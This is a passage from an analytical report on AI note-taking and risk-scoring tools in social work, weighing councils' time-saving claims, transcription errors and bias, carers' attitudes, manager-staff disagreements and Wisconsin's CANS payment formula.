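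Some of the benefits would not appear in a measure of minutes saved. Social workers told the researchers that they felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to look at a laptop. One used the time to message the children she worked with and ask about their day at school, which was more contact than the law required. Others were working close to nine to five for the first time in years. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in the British Association of Social Workers' magazine, *Professional Social Work*, quotes one as saying, "I'm not turning my laptop on at the weekend". Neurodivergent staff found the tools especially helpful.

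### How councils get their figures

The figures that councils publish are more precise than the interviews, and usually higher. Several come from short pilots with about 20 people.

Swindon's 63% time saving is the best-known figure because ministers have repeated it. According to Digital Watch's *AI software enhances social workers’ engagement*, 19 social workers took part in the trial. Community Care reports that the time they spent on follow-up case notes fell from four hours to an hour and a half. The headline figure almost certainly comes from this 62.5% fall.

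The average assessment conversation in Swindon also fell from 90 minutes to 35. Part of the explanation may be that social workers no longer stopped to write. Morgan said some of his staff thought manual recording took 30% to 40% of the time in complex meetings, but cutting a 90-minute conversation by 40% would still leave 54 minutes. The cases in the trial may have been simpler than usual, or the social workers may have spent less time talking with each person, which is the opposite of what ministers promise.

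Somerset's figures are larger. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin*, practitioners in a 20-person pilot reported saving about 11 hours a week each, and business support staff five. The council put the overall fall in weekly administration at 46%. If that applies to the practitioners, they had been spending about 24 hours a week on administration. This is possible, since *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on writing of some kind, or about 25 hours of a 37-hour week. But that total includes emails and data entry, which a tool that records conversations would not remove.

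Social workers in Kingston reported finishing case notes and assessments 50% to 60% faster. According to the Local Government Association, the supplier, Beam, gave them hands-on training with role-play and then offered on-site shadowing. A pilot with this much support probably shows the tool at its best, and savings could be smaller once a council extends it to hundreds of staff who did not ask for it.

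The largest claimed time saving in English social care, 225,000 hours a year, comes from Lancashire County Council. Potter (2026) reports it in *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually*, an article in the trade magazine Healthcare Digital. The headline presents the hours as a potential saving, but the summary presents them as hours the council already saves. Such a total is normally calculated by multiplying the hours each user saves in a week by the number of users and the number of working weeks. Over 45 weeks, 225,000 hours is 5,000 hours a week, which would take 1,000 people saving five hours each or 2,500 saving two. The total is only a claim without those numbers and an account of who measured the weekly saving and how.

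A comparable total for the probation service comes from the National Audit Office, whose *Productivity improvement* is a case study of Justice Transcribe, a tool that the Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service developed for officers who supervise offenders. Scottish Legal News' *England* gives the estimate as 450,000 staff hours a year across England and Wales. The auditors have no product to sell, so their figure deserves more weight than a supplier's, but it is also an estimate of what the tool could save.

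### The Minute pilot

The broadest British pilot in local government tested Minute, a transcription tool built by i.AI, the government's AI team. According to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*, i.AI chose 25 of the 52 councils that applied for a six-week trial in 2025. Of these, 22 took part, with more than 400 users in services from social care to planning.

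Many users in i.AI's pilot reported saving time and producing better documents. Some said the tool had halved their note-taking, and one council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%, depending on the type of meeting. Councils gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the tool. The pilot also identified more than 40 uses in which social workers had to complete long forms, reports or assessments. But the savings are users' own estimates, i.AI evaluated its own product, and there was no comparison group.

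The pilot is more informative about costs. Transcribing a meeting cost about 50p, and running the tool cost less than £3 per user per month, or less than £3,600 a year for 100 users. Staff time cost much more. Each council had to check that the tool met data protection, security and equality rules before using it, which took 41% of councils more than a month. Nearly two-thirds of councils rated their workforce's digital skills as at least a moderate barrier, and one found that some staff did not know what a browser was.

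Three of the 25 councils dropped out after the first discussions, most often because they could not spare people for training and testing. A staff shortage can make a time-saving tool attractive but also leave a council unable to try it.

### Why nobody knows the average saving

In *Measuring up*, a May 2026 Ada Lovelace Institute briefing on AI and productivity across the British public sector, Parker (2026) explains that some studies ask people to estimate how much time AI has saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer. People are also very poor judges of how they spend their time. Researchers rarely count the cost of the technology over its lifetime or follow up after a pilot ends, and AI companies shape much of what gets studied. According to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*, some researchers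 ask language models which tasks language models can do.

The briefing also warns against relying on single studies. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) quotes the briefing's point that one estimate can contribute to decisions "to spend billions". A small example from social care is the 63% figure, which comes from 19 social workers in Swindon.

Studies from other services suggest what a controlled trial in social care might find. Meers and colleagues cite health care trials in which AI note-taking significantly reduced the time clinicians spent on documentation but did not change the time they spent with patients. CASCAIDr points to pilots of Microsoft Copilot in government departments, where saving time on individual tasks did not automatically make the departments more productive. One likely reason is that the savings come in small pieces,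 and ten minutes after one meeting and five after another may not be enough to finish another piece of work.

A council could run such a trial cheaply. Few councils can train everyone at once, so they could randomly choose which teams get the tool first and compare them with the teams still waiting. The case management system already records when each assessment started and finished. Those dates would not capture evening work, so both groups would also need to keep time diaries. The comparison would show whether people get their assessments sooner, which matters more to them than how long staff spend typing.

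### Errors in the record

Even the most enthusiastic users the institute interviewed had seen the software make mistakes. In the most serious example, a draft described a person as having suicidal thoughts when nobody had mentioned suicide. The social worker removed the claim before the note reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong names or "gibberish", and talk about a pet cat ended up in a child's file. In one case, remarks about the weather or somebody's pets crowded out the fact that a child was distressed by her parents' rows.

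Social workers also found the tone of some drafts too academic and formal, and one called the way the tool referred to children in her care "horrific". Records matter to the people they describe, sometimes decades later, when adults who grew up in care ask to read their files.

None of the interviewees said errors had got through in their own work, but several had seen them in colleagues' work. At least some social workers must therefore be missing errors while feeling confident that they catch them.

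Councils tend to report the accuracy of the transcript, which doesn't show how serious the errors are or whether the summary is reliable. Coram (2025), a children's charity, reports that Kingston's pilot achieved over 96% accuracy against a target of 85%. If this is a count of words, the software could get up to 360 words wrong in an hour's conversation of 9,000 words (150 a minute). Most of those errors would be harmless, but a missing "not" would matter. Even if every word is transcribed correctly, the summary can still add something nobody said or leave out something important.

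These examples come from software people used in 2025. Parker noted in November 2025 that newer models transcribed far more accurately than earlier ones, and language models have advanced a great deal in the year since, so inventions like the suicidal thoughts are probably rarer now. Some of the other faults came from how people set the tools up. Morgan said a general meeting template in Magic Notes would include the weather and the football results, while a formal supervision template would leave them out. His council gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to work from. But a social worker who has read 50 clean drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully.

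Bias in AI-written notes is harder to catch than invented details. *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, from the London School of Economics, reports that when a language model wrote and summarised case notes, it was more likely to omit women's physical and mental health needs than similar needs in men, or to describe them in milder terms. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men. This could affect how much care a woman gets, because councils decide eligibility partly from the written assessment.

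A social worker checking one summary would probably miss this bias. A note that an older woman "manages with some difficulty" may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many summaries of men and women with similar needs, which councils or suppliers would have to compare. According to the LSE's article, it is unclear which models councils are using, so the finding does not show that any particular product has this bias.

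### Who is responsible for checking

Every authority and company in the institute's study relied on social workers to check the AI's drafts. Social workers generally accepted this as part of their professional accountability, but they had no shared idea of what checking involved. Some read a draft for two minutes before pasting it into the case system, while others spent an hour or more. Parker argues that councils should set aside some of the saved time for checking instead of treating all of it as an efficiency saving.

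Morgan's council also has first-line managers check for notes that are not personal to the family or that sound machine-written. This is sensible, but any estimate of time saved should subtract the managers' time, which a survey of social workers alone will not measure.

It is unclear who would be at fault if an error in an AI draft led to a wrong decision about someone's care. The institute warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences. Bruff asked whether they should answer for faults in models built by Silicon Valley companies. Parker says Britain has little regulation of the underlying models, so frontline staff may be taking on risks they cannot assess. Participants in discussions described in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* asked the regulator to consider issuing guidance before problems turned into disciplinary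 cases. Some worried that detailed rules would conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own practice.

In 2025 some authorities banned AI note-taking tools from assessments required by law, safeguarding work and decisions about a person's mental capacity, while others allowed them in all three if the person consented and the worker reviewed the draft. Some police forces did not allow AI recording in joint meetings with social workers and children. In many places social workers had to decide for themselves where the tools were safe to use.

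They also had to handle consent. Bruff and Morgan both report that few families objected. But consent means less in a crisis, or when a person has trouble understanding what the software does. Some children were uncomfortable because they had bad memories of recorded police interviews. In Dumfries and Galloway, the people who refused were parents or carers. Morgan thought children might be more likely to go along with an adult's request, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't mind.

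### What carers think of a machine taking notes

Meers and colleagues tested how much it matters to the public that social workers check AI-written notes. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,102. About half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment. Each participant read about Alex, who has a long-term health condition and becomes tearful during an assessment at home. In one version, the social worker typed notes. In another, AI software recorded the conversation and wrote a summary, which the social worker checked and corrected. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it.

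Participants then said whether they agreed with nine statements about the fairness of the process. For five of these statements, the table shows the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process... | Worker's own notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| Was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
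| Gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 53 | 27 | −17 |
| Respected privacy and confidentiality | 53 | 15 | −3 |

Carers rated the checked AI summary about as highly as the worker's own notes on six of the nine statements, with no statistically significant differences in average rating. They rated it lower on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only the information needed. They rated the unchecked summary much lower on almost every statement.

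The experiment used an invented case and a panel that does not represent all carers. The large gap between the checked and unchecked versions still matters, because real practice falls somewhere between them. Participants read that the social worker had made sure the summary was accurate, but in practice a social worker might only skim it for two minutes before the next appointment. Councils may promise families a human check, but few measure this checking.

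In their written comments, most participants accepted the tools on conditions, usually that somebody checks the output and the person being assessed agrees to it. Some also wanted that person to see and correct the summary. This would be a good safeguard against invented details, since the person knows what was said, but it would take more of the social worker's time.

### From hours to money

Suppose an AI tool saves each of 100 social workers three hours of drafting a week but adds one hour of checking. Together they gain 200 hours a week, equivalent to about 5.4 full-time posts of 37 hours. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference to the result.

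| Social workers using the tool | Drafting hours saved by each | Checking hours added for each | Total hours freed a week | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 200 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 800 | 21.6 |

The third row uses the take-up rate in Dumfries and Galloway, about 27% of trained staff. The last row applies the best result from that council's pilot to everybody, as some forecasts do.

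At an illustrative £50,000 a post, 5.4 posts cost £270,000 a year. The council saves that money only if it can pool the two hours a week freed by each of 100 social workers and cut posts. Managers would have to take all the cases from five or six social workers and share them among the other 94 or 95, whose caseloads would rise by nearly 6%. With the average English children's caseload of 15.2, that is almost one more case each. Pooling is harder in a small team, because ten people free only 20 hours a week between them, about half a post.

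Councils could save money more easily by using the freed hours to cover vacancies. In England, 14% of children's social worker posts are empty. At that rate, a service with 100 people in post has about 16 vacancies. The freed hours would cover a third of them, so the council could use fewer agency workers without making anyone redundant. Existing staff would still have to take on the extra cases.

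All of this assumes that people work only the hours they are paid for. In Dumfries and Galloway, children and families staff were working an average of nine unpaid hours a week, and the pilot in the adult support and protection team saved up to nine. Nobody has shown that both figures apply to the same people. But if a social worker with a 37-hour contract had been working 46 hours and the tool saved her nine, she would go home on time. She would handle the same cases for the same salary, and the council's spending would not change.

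This is a real benefit, but it does not give the council spare capacity. The council never paid for those nine hours, so if it removed posts on the strength of them, the remaining staff would probably have to start working unpaid again. The council could still save money indirectly, although that was not Morgan's aim. Social workers who have their evenings back may be less likely to resign or fall ill, and the council avoids the cost of replacing each one who stays.

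### Families, staff, caseloads or job cuts

Councils rarely decided in advance how to use any time saved. Bruff said that many expected several benefits at once, including efficiency, better relationships with families and a better work-life balance for staff, without addressing the trade-offs. If a social worker spends a saved hour with her own children, she cannot also spend it with the families she supports or on an extra assessment.

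He described two authorities that bought the tool for different reasons. One wanted to reduce its backlog. Its social workers got through many more cases, but they were disappointed because they still worked very long hours and felt that their time with each person was as poor as before. The other wanted to improve work-life balance. Its social workers were enthusiastic about logging off at five but had less to say about any deeper improvement in their work with families.

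Although some social workers were disappointed, using the saved time to see more people helps those on waiting lists. Hundreds of thousands of people in England are waiting for care, an assessment or a review, so councils have a strong argument for using the time this way. One social worker in the study was seeing four times as many people a month. A manager wanted to test whether staff could move from one home visit a day to two. On Swindon's figures this looks feasible, since two assessments with the tool would take a little over four hours, less than one took before. But each extra assessment also brings travel, phone calls, a care plan and later reviews, and the software does not do most of that work.

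Most of the social workers interviewed in 2025 felt that they kept the saved time and could decide how to use it. One team leader thought this could change if the service set new targets. Bruff had already heard of junior managers who set a minimum number of people for staff to see each week now that they had the tool. Parker warned in *Measuring up* that higher caseloads could eventually reduce productivity by increasing stress and resignations or leaving less time to check quality. Worcestershire's plan to remove 22 posts, which Eichler reported, is the clearest English example of a council proposing to use the saved time to cut jobs.

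Most councils would struggle to show where the saved time went, because their evaluations count hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and the length of waiting lists. Some of the managers interviewed were under pressure to show a return on the investment. One social worker said her team discussed how much time the tool saved, "rather than a quality aspect". A few better-resourced authorities evaluated the tools more fully, and some involved people who had grown up in care.

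Dumfries and Galloway is in a better position than most to tell whether the tool saves time, because it measured how its children and families staff spent their week before it bought the software. Morgan planned to repeat the measurement once the tool had been in full use for 12 months, to see whether staff were spending more time with children and their families.

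## Where do managers and frontline staff disagree?

Managers and frontline staff agree that social workers spend too long on paperwork, and most people in both groups think AI can help with it. They disagree more about tools that score families, the extra work a new system brings and who should answer for its mistakes. Leaders often attribute staff doubts to poor technical knowledge or fear of losing jobs. That is true of some staff, but many objections are practical, and explaining the technology better would not resolve them.

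### How leaders explain staff doubts

Kawakami and colleagues designed their 2024 study to examine the people with power over AI in public agencies, because earlier research had mostly covered frontline staff and the public. They emailed the leaders of 19 American agencies that were using, had considered or had dropped AI tools in human services. Four agencies replied and three took part. A contact at each agency then put the researchers in touch with colleagues.

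The 16 participants were six agency leaders, six people who built or evaluated AI tools, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. The researchers interviewed them alone or in pairs in 90-minute sessions and asked what an agency should consider before adopting a tool.

Most of the leaders and developers wanted their agency to use more AI. They described trying to "convince" frontline staff of its value, usually with little success. One leader thought predictive analytics would be a "win-win situation" but found it hard to persuade "non-data people". A developer blamed popular media for making algorithms seem all-knowing, and said staff feared the tool would replace them and that "no matter how much we voice that, that concern is present". Another hoped to measure how accurate and fair workers' own decisions were, so that staff would see that they too follow a kind of algorithm.

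Frontline staff had other worries. One worker who had helped pilot a tool was tired of hearing that it only required people to push a button. The worker said the tool would be only as good as its data, and somebody would have to make sure that staff entered the data consistently, even though offices prioritize different information. Each extra task looks small to people who do not have to do it, but the worker called the combined effect "death by a 1,000 cuts".

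A developer at another agency confirmed the problem. A researcher there had warned that a new tool would mean more data entry for frontline staff. The developers considered filling in the fields automatically but could not, because they did not control the system that held the data.

A worker could understand machine learning and still object to the typing involved. Leaders don't address that objection by explaining the model again or promising that nobody will lose their job. They are sometimes right that staff lack technical knowledge, as call screeners in Allegheny County did hold some mistaken theories about their risk score. But the frontline workers in Kawakami's study thought their leaders' lack of knowledge about the daily work was the more serious gap.

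The study included only four frontline staff, all from one agency, whose own contact introduced them to the researchers. It is therefore much better evidence of what leaders believe about staff than of what staff believe. The leaders may also be unusual, because the researchers suspect that these agencies had thought about AI more carefully than most.

Some people on the management side also had doubts. One member of a development team was wary of using algorithms for decisions about people with little power, and complained that agencies choose tools to meet their own objectives, such as federal targets, rather than families' wishes. The developer added that "people are tired of me saying" this. Few leaders or developers shared these views, although a director at one agency had stopped a child welfare risk score before its launch.

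### How wide is the gap?

A larger survey suggests that managers are a little keener on AI than their staff. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. They collected the answers in March 2025 and published the results in November 2026. 73% of those who supervised others were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with 60% of those who did not.

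Part of this gap probably exists because more supervisors had used AI: 84%, compared with 68% of other staff. About 75% of people who had used AI were optimistic, compared with fewer than 40% of those who had not. If only experience with AI mattered, the difference in use would produce a gap in optimism of about six percentage points, a little under half the actual gap. This estimate assumes that using AI makes people optimistic, but optimists may be quicker to try it. Supervisors made up 40% of the sample, so most of them were probably team leaders rather than directors who buy software.

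Staff in the survey worried more about security and privacy than about losing their jobs. More than 70% of both AI users and non-users were concerned about security and privacy, while 16% of users and 23% of non-users were worried about job security. Fear of job losses may have grown since. In June 2026 the GMB, a general trade union, reported in *Half workers worried AI will take their job* (2026) that 48% of more than 5,000 workers across various sectors were worried AI would take their jobs. The two polls covered different people and asked different questions, so they do not measure a trend. Still, a manager could hardly call the fear a misunderstanding after Worcestershire proposed to remove 22 social care posts while introducing an AI tool.

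Staff are also ahead of their employers in using AI. In UK social welfare and housing, 54% of respondents had used some form of AI at work, and 43% said their organisation had adopted it. This 11-point gap is much narrower than the whole UK sample's (61% against 36%), which fits the evidence that councils themselves brought transcription tools into social care. In the same field in the United States, the figures were 45% and 20%.

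These figures are rough. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, an online panel, and did not weight the answers to match the workforce. Panel members may be more comfortable with technology than most public servants. Only 188 respondents across all countries worked in social welfare and housing, about 110 of them in the UK. Even with a random sample of 110, each UK percentage could easily be nine points too high or too low. Some staff may also not know what their employer has bought.

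English research on social workers also found unofficial use of AI. Of the 155 social workers who answered a survey in March 2025, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without that direction (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025, *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*). The charity Research in Practice carried out the study for Social Work England, the profession's regulator. The real share using AI without direction may be higher, because focus group participants said social workers could be reluctant to tell their employer.

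*No one is talking to Practice Educators about Generative Artificial Intelligence* also found secrecy among social workers who supervise students on placement. In this small British study, a few were experimenting with AI, often covertly, and none knew of an AI policy at their workplace. Managers in such workplaces cannot find out which tasks staff want help with, or stop them from pasting a family's details into a public chatbot.

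Many social workers have little influence over what their employer buys. For *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (2026), Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues worked with the National Association of Social Workers to survey 1,179 American social workers between October 2025 and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 42% had no role in decisions about adopting AI and 25% could give their opinion but not decide. Many respondents worked for themselves in private practice, so the share without a say is probably higher among agency employees. AI use was higher among respondents in administration and management (78%) than among those in child welfare and family services (61%).

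### Warmer to note-taking than to risk scores

Attitudes depend heavily on the tool. In early 2023, before transcription tools had spread, Wassall and colleagues interviewed 13 people in British social work: five frontline practitioners, five people in policy or management roles and three academics. All 13 opposed using algorithms to support decisions about people. Some objected on principle, because having a machine decide about you can feel horrible. Others thought the records leave out too much of what a social worker notices, such as "the feel of when you go into a house".

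The same people were interested in AI that would reduce administration, but not all of them wanted it to listen to their conversations. The interviewers, who were using transcription software themselves, asked whether something similar would help. Two practitioners were enthusiastic, and one expected it to save hours every week. Two others feared that it would miss non-verbal signals and make families less likely to chat. Casual remarks that a family may think irrelevant sometimes help a social worker understand the situation.

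By 2025 many more social workers had tried the tools. Rothera and Macdonald asked social workers, employers and educators what AI could do for the profession. Of the 203 who responded, 83% agreed that it could reduce the administrative burden and 69% that it could improve the quality and consistency of case records. Only 48% thought it could help social workers make better-informed decisions, and 46% that it could help identify needs and risks earlier. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may be too high or too low, but that would not easily explain the 35-point difference between the same group's answers on administration and on decisions.

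The American survey found a similar pattern among people who already used each kind of tool.

| AI tool (number of users who rated it) | Very or extremely useful | Slightly or not at all useful |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence and reports (373) | 73% | 9% |
| Clinical documentation (337) | 71% | 8% |
| Case management software with AI (56) | 66% | 11% |
| Assessing a client's mental health (56) | 59% | 13% |
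| Predictive analytics for risk assessment (49) | 39% | 33% |

Only 49 people rated predictive analytics, and more than half of the sample worked in clinical mental health, so few of them could have been using a child welfare risk score. Still, even the people who used predictive tools found them less helpful than users of writing tools found theirs.

A social worker can check an AI-drafted note against her memory of the visit, but she has no similar way to check a predicted 14% chance of removal from home. The note also leaves the decision with her, while a risk score gives her manager a reason to question it. She benefits from faster notes herself, but more consistent decisions mainly benefit the agency. These differences would make many workers prefer note-taking tools even if both kinds of tool worked equally well.

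The kind of tool people have in mind may also explain why studies differ on how much bias concerns them. Nearly 70% of the social welfare and housing staff in the multi-country survey were concerned about bias in AI, compared with about half of those in technology jobs. But Rothera and Macdonald found that bias was not a strong theme among English social workers and employers. The multi-country survey asked about bias directly, which prompts people to worry about it. The English respondents mostly had experience of transcription and drafting tools, in which bias is hard to see, so the fact that they said relatively little about bias is weak evidence that these tools are fair.

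Some social workers reject AI of every kind. In the American survey, 44% agreed that AI was a negative development for social work and 31% disagreed. Of the 407 comments respondents added at the end, 202 raised ethical concerns, including the water and energy that data centres use, and 115 expressed a general dislike of AI. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, but managers will not win over someone who objects to data centres by promising accurate transcripts.

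### What the tool is for

Agencies buy risk models to make important decisions more consistent. One practitioner in Wassall's study thought this solved "a problem that doesn't exist", because British social workers already make the big decisions with a manager, or jointly with health services and the police. The practitioner found the small daily decisions hardest, which nobody else sees. The experiments on inconsistent judgement suggest that the practitioner was too confident about the big decisions, although most tested people working alone. Even so, the practitioner described a need that the risk models do not meet, which is useful for buyers to know.

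Wassall and colleagues asked what AI should do instead, and the most common answer was to find services. One social worker described looking for a counselling provider that takes 11-year-old boys affected by domestic abuse and accepts referrals from the right borough. The details may be on an obscure web page, and several colleagues may be searching for the same thing. Another had built a shared spreadsheet of local services but had no time to keep it up to date. Software that kept such a list current would save time and leave all the judgement to staff, but it would do little to protect a director after a scandal.

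Managers and staff also disagree about why social care makes poor use of its data. Many of the policy and academic participants blamed practitioners, who they thought did not understand the data's value or trusted intuition too much. Some practitioners replied that the data was of no use to them. One believed that councils collected it mainly to prove that social workers were doing what managers told them. Another participant pointed out that case management systems in adult social care already use a formula to turn a social worker's assessment into an indicative budget for the person's care. This participant did not know who had set the formula's weights and thought algorithms had arrived "by stealth".

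Managers and frontline staff come closest to agreeing on paperwork. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for the government's National Workload Action Group, separates the "function" of social work from its "overheads", and few social workers would defend the overheads. The two sides disagree about which writing counts as overhead. Typing up a meeting plainly does, but deciding what a child's silence meant is part of the assessment, even if the social worker does it while typing. One social work manager in the English study wanted AI to criticise and improve case records but never to write them. Many social workers who used AI wanted limits on it. Some would keep it to administrative tasks, and one said assessment and critical thinking should stay with social workers.

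### Who does the added work

A new tool usually creates work as well as removing it, and the people who approve the purchase seldom do that work. Risk scores mostly add data entry, as the frontline worker in Kawakami's study complained. Transcription tools add checking and correcting. Social workers told Rothera and Macdonald that AI drafts need a lot of editing and that people should set aside time for it. One practice leader's team reviewed 20 cases in which staff had used generative AI and found that it had saved time but sometimes missed critical information. The team then began developing a stricter checking process, which also takes time.

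One English employer had already made decisions about its administrators' time on the assumption that AI would take the notes in meetings with other agencies. The police then refused to allow AI in meetings they attended until they were satisfied with its data protection. The dispute eventually ended, but until then the employer did not have the saving it had planned for.

Employers tend to describe such problems differently. When Rothera and Macdonald asked them about barriers to AI, they ranked cost first, gaps in understanding of AI second and organisational culture third, which included resistance to change and fear of the unknown. English employers therefore gave some of the same explanations as the American leaders. Some of what employers call resistance may be a reasonable estimate of the extra work.

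Past experience also affects how staff respond to promises that technology will save time. Several participants in Wassall's study said managers had presented technology as a solution before and it had not worked. The Roosevelt Institute describes an extreme American case, in which Indiana replaced face-to-face interviews for health coverage and food assistance with online forms and a call centre. Denied applications rose by 50%, the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. That benefits system predates generative AI, so it is a poor guide to how well a modern transcription tool will work, but failures like it make staff suspicious.

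Extra work can also come from higher targets. In the multi-country survey, 29% of people who had used generative AI said it had increased what their employer expected of them. South Africa accounts for most of this, with more than half saying so, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. In early 2025, only a minority of British and American staff reported rising expectations. Workers often did benefit from the time saved, since 67% of users across the survey said AI had freed them for more creative or enjoyable tasks. But the survey predates much of the recent spread of transcription tools.

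### What counts as success

Ministers, regulators and unions all say that AI should free social workers to spend time with people. Sarah Blackmore, an executive director at Social Work England, makes the case in almost the same words as the government. In *Innovation, AI and social work practice* (2026), she writes that social workers are increasingly embracing AI to "free up time to focus more on relationships". This shared aim leaves open what should happen when a council also needs to save money.

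UNISON, the largest union in UK social care, accepts that AI can relieve workers of repetitive tasks and make work safer and more accessible. But in *AI must be used to enhance public services, not replace workers* (2025), it said employers must use AI "to enhance jobs and services, not cut corners, costs and human input". By this standard, Worcestershire's proposal would fail even if the software worked perfectly. A finance director could consider the same result a success as long as services did not get worse.

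*Artificial Intelligence in Public Services*, a conference motion from UNISON's Welsh branch, calls for partnerships between government, employers, workers and unions so that productivity gains benefit both staff and the people who use services. The branch had already written guidance on "managing technology that manages people" with public employers and the Welsh government. An agreement between these groups would require a council to state, before buying a tool, how much of the saved time it will use for extra cases, which few English councils have done.

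Managers and social workers can also value different things in the same good result. One practice leader in the English study reported that supervisors were approving reports with fewer revisions. Another said that staff who used to dread meetings because they had to take the notes now had much higher morale. One social worker, who has dyslexia and suspects they also have ADHD, had nearly left the profession several times because of the administration, and said AI had changed the work completely. Keeping that social worker also matters to a council that is short of staff.

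Unions have also tried to inform politicians about staff's experiences. The Social Workers Union's *UK Parliament Cross Party Group for Social Work webinar* (2026) invited members of the union and of the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) to tell MPs on 5 November 2026 how they were using AI at work.

### Who answers for errors

BASW, the profession's main membership body, has not opposed AI. Andrew Reece, one of its officers in England, argued that AI is here to stay and social work needs to "tame" it (Reece, 2025). He wanted every employer to tell its social workers which uses of the available tools were acceptable. In March 2025 the association published *Generative AI and Social Work* (BASW, 2025), initial guidance that relates the use of generative AI to its code of ethics. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports that BASW warned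 about biased or misleading output and breaches of privacy, and again asked employers for clear rules and training.

Clear rules matter to staff partly because they help settle who is at fault. If a council has approved a tool for assessments and trained people to check the drafts, a social worker who followed the procedure has a defence when an error gets through. A social worker who used a chatbot without any guidance has a much weaker defence.

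Social Work England, the regulator, accepts in *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, its summary of research it commissioned, that it is not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's developer is accountable for what AI produces. Many of the people the researchers consulted thought social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their own records. The summary also gives employers duties to buy tools responsibly, check the quality of their output and supervise their use. It is reasonable to hold social workers responsible for AI errors only if they have been taught what to look for, but 86% of those in the survey who had graduated in the previous five years had received no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

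National guidance may not reach staff. Only 8% of UK respondents in the multi-country survey had heard of the British government's framework for generative AI more than a year after it was published, and frontline staff knew less about such guidelines than other staff.

Liability can also affect whether people use a tool. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) distinguish an organisation's decision to buy a tool from a worker's decision to consult it. They interviewed 16 American experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, and found that the worker's decision depends partly on the legal, professional and political consequences for them. Only four of the experts came from public health and welfare. One of these four said that a person's mistake can usually be explained, for example by carelessness, but an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain.

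In Kawakami's study, a frontline worker and a leader disagreed about involving lawyers. The worker wanted legal advice early and often, because child welfare work rests on law. The leader preferred to "stay away from the attorneys", who in the leader's view considered a tool's risks but never its benefits to families. Each position suits the person's job, since the leader loses a project if the lawyers object, while the worker may have to defend a decision in court.

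Another frontline worker had piloted a tool to help decide whether children in care could return home. The worker imagined a parent's lawyer telling the judge that the agency's own software rated the family as probably fine, when the worker knew there was still violence in the home.

Transcription tools raise a similar problem. A person who developed systems for social work told Rothera and Macdonald that a stored transcript might be disclosed later, when someone asks to see their file or disputes a decision. In a dispute, people might trust the uncorrected transcript over the social worker's corrected notes.

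## What happens when a required tool does not fit the work?

Staff can ignore an optional tool, and most of the people Dumfries and Galloway trained on its transcription software did not use it regularly. When a state or national government requires a tool, staff can't ignore it, but they still choose what to enter. Caseworkers in Wisconsin used this discretion with a scored assessment of foster children, as did social workers in England and Wales with a national recording system. In both places the software kept running, but the records became less reliable.

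### How one score came to set care, placement and pay

Saxena and Guha studied a private non-profit agency in a Wisconsin city for two years. The state pays the agency to work with families once investigators have confirmed abuse or neglect, and the agency must use the tools the state chooses. They observed 80 team meetings, 25 held early in a case and 55 held later to review where a child should live permanently. They also interviewed 20 staff.

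One of the required tools is CANS, the structured assessment of children's needs and strengths. It has 104 items in eight groups. Its designers meant it as a common language, so that everyone involved with a child could agree on what the child needed and plan care around that. They did not build it to predict or calculate anything. The state later attached a calculation to the scores, which works like this:

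1. Within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, a caseworker scores the items, using what the foster parents report about the child's recent behaviour.
2. The software works out the child's level of need and recommends mental health services.
3. It matches the level of need to a level of foster home, from 1 to 5. Foster parents at higher levels have more training.
4. From the level of need and the type of home, it calculates what the state pays the foster parents.
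5. The caseworker repeats the assessment every six months.

Each step is reasonable on its own. Children with greater needs require more skilled care, which costs more. Policymakers also saw the formula as an unbiased way to allocate money, and they expected costs to fall as good care reduced the children's needs. But the foster parents who supplied the information knew that a higher score meant a higher payment.

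The formula therefore rewards the wrong results. A foster parent who takes a child to therapy and helps the child settle can expect a lower payment at the next six-monthly review. One supervisor said such parents were getting half the rate of others who put in no effort. Another said foster parents who had received $1,500 for their last child would demand $1,500 for the next.

Caseworkers often went along with inflated scores, usually for the child's sake. They thought the basic rate was too low, and good foster homes were scarce. If a foster family gave up, the child would have to move again, and repeated moves are associated with poor wellbeing.

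Other people who score CANS have different reasons to score needs higher or lower. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which clinical therapists found more mental health needs than caseworkers did. The therapists had medical training, but they also earned money from treating the needs they found. Caseworkers had to find a service and book the appointments.

| Who supplies or enters the scores | Reason to report more need | Reason to report less need |
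|---|---|---|
| Foster parents | Higher payment | Little or none |
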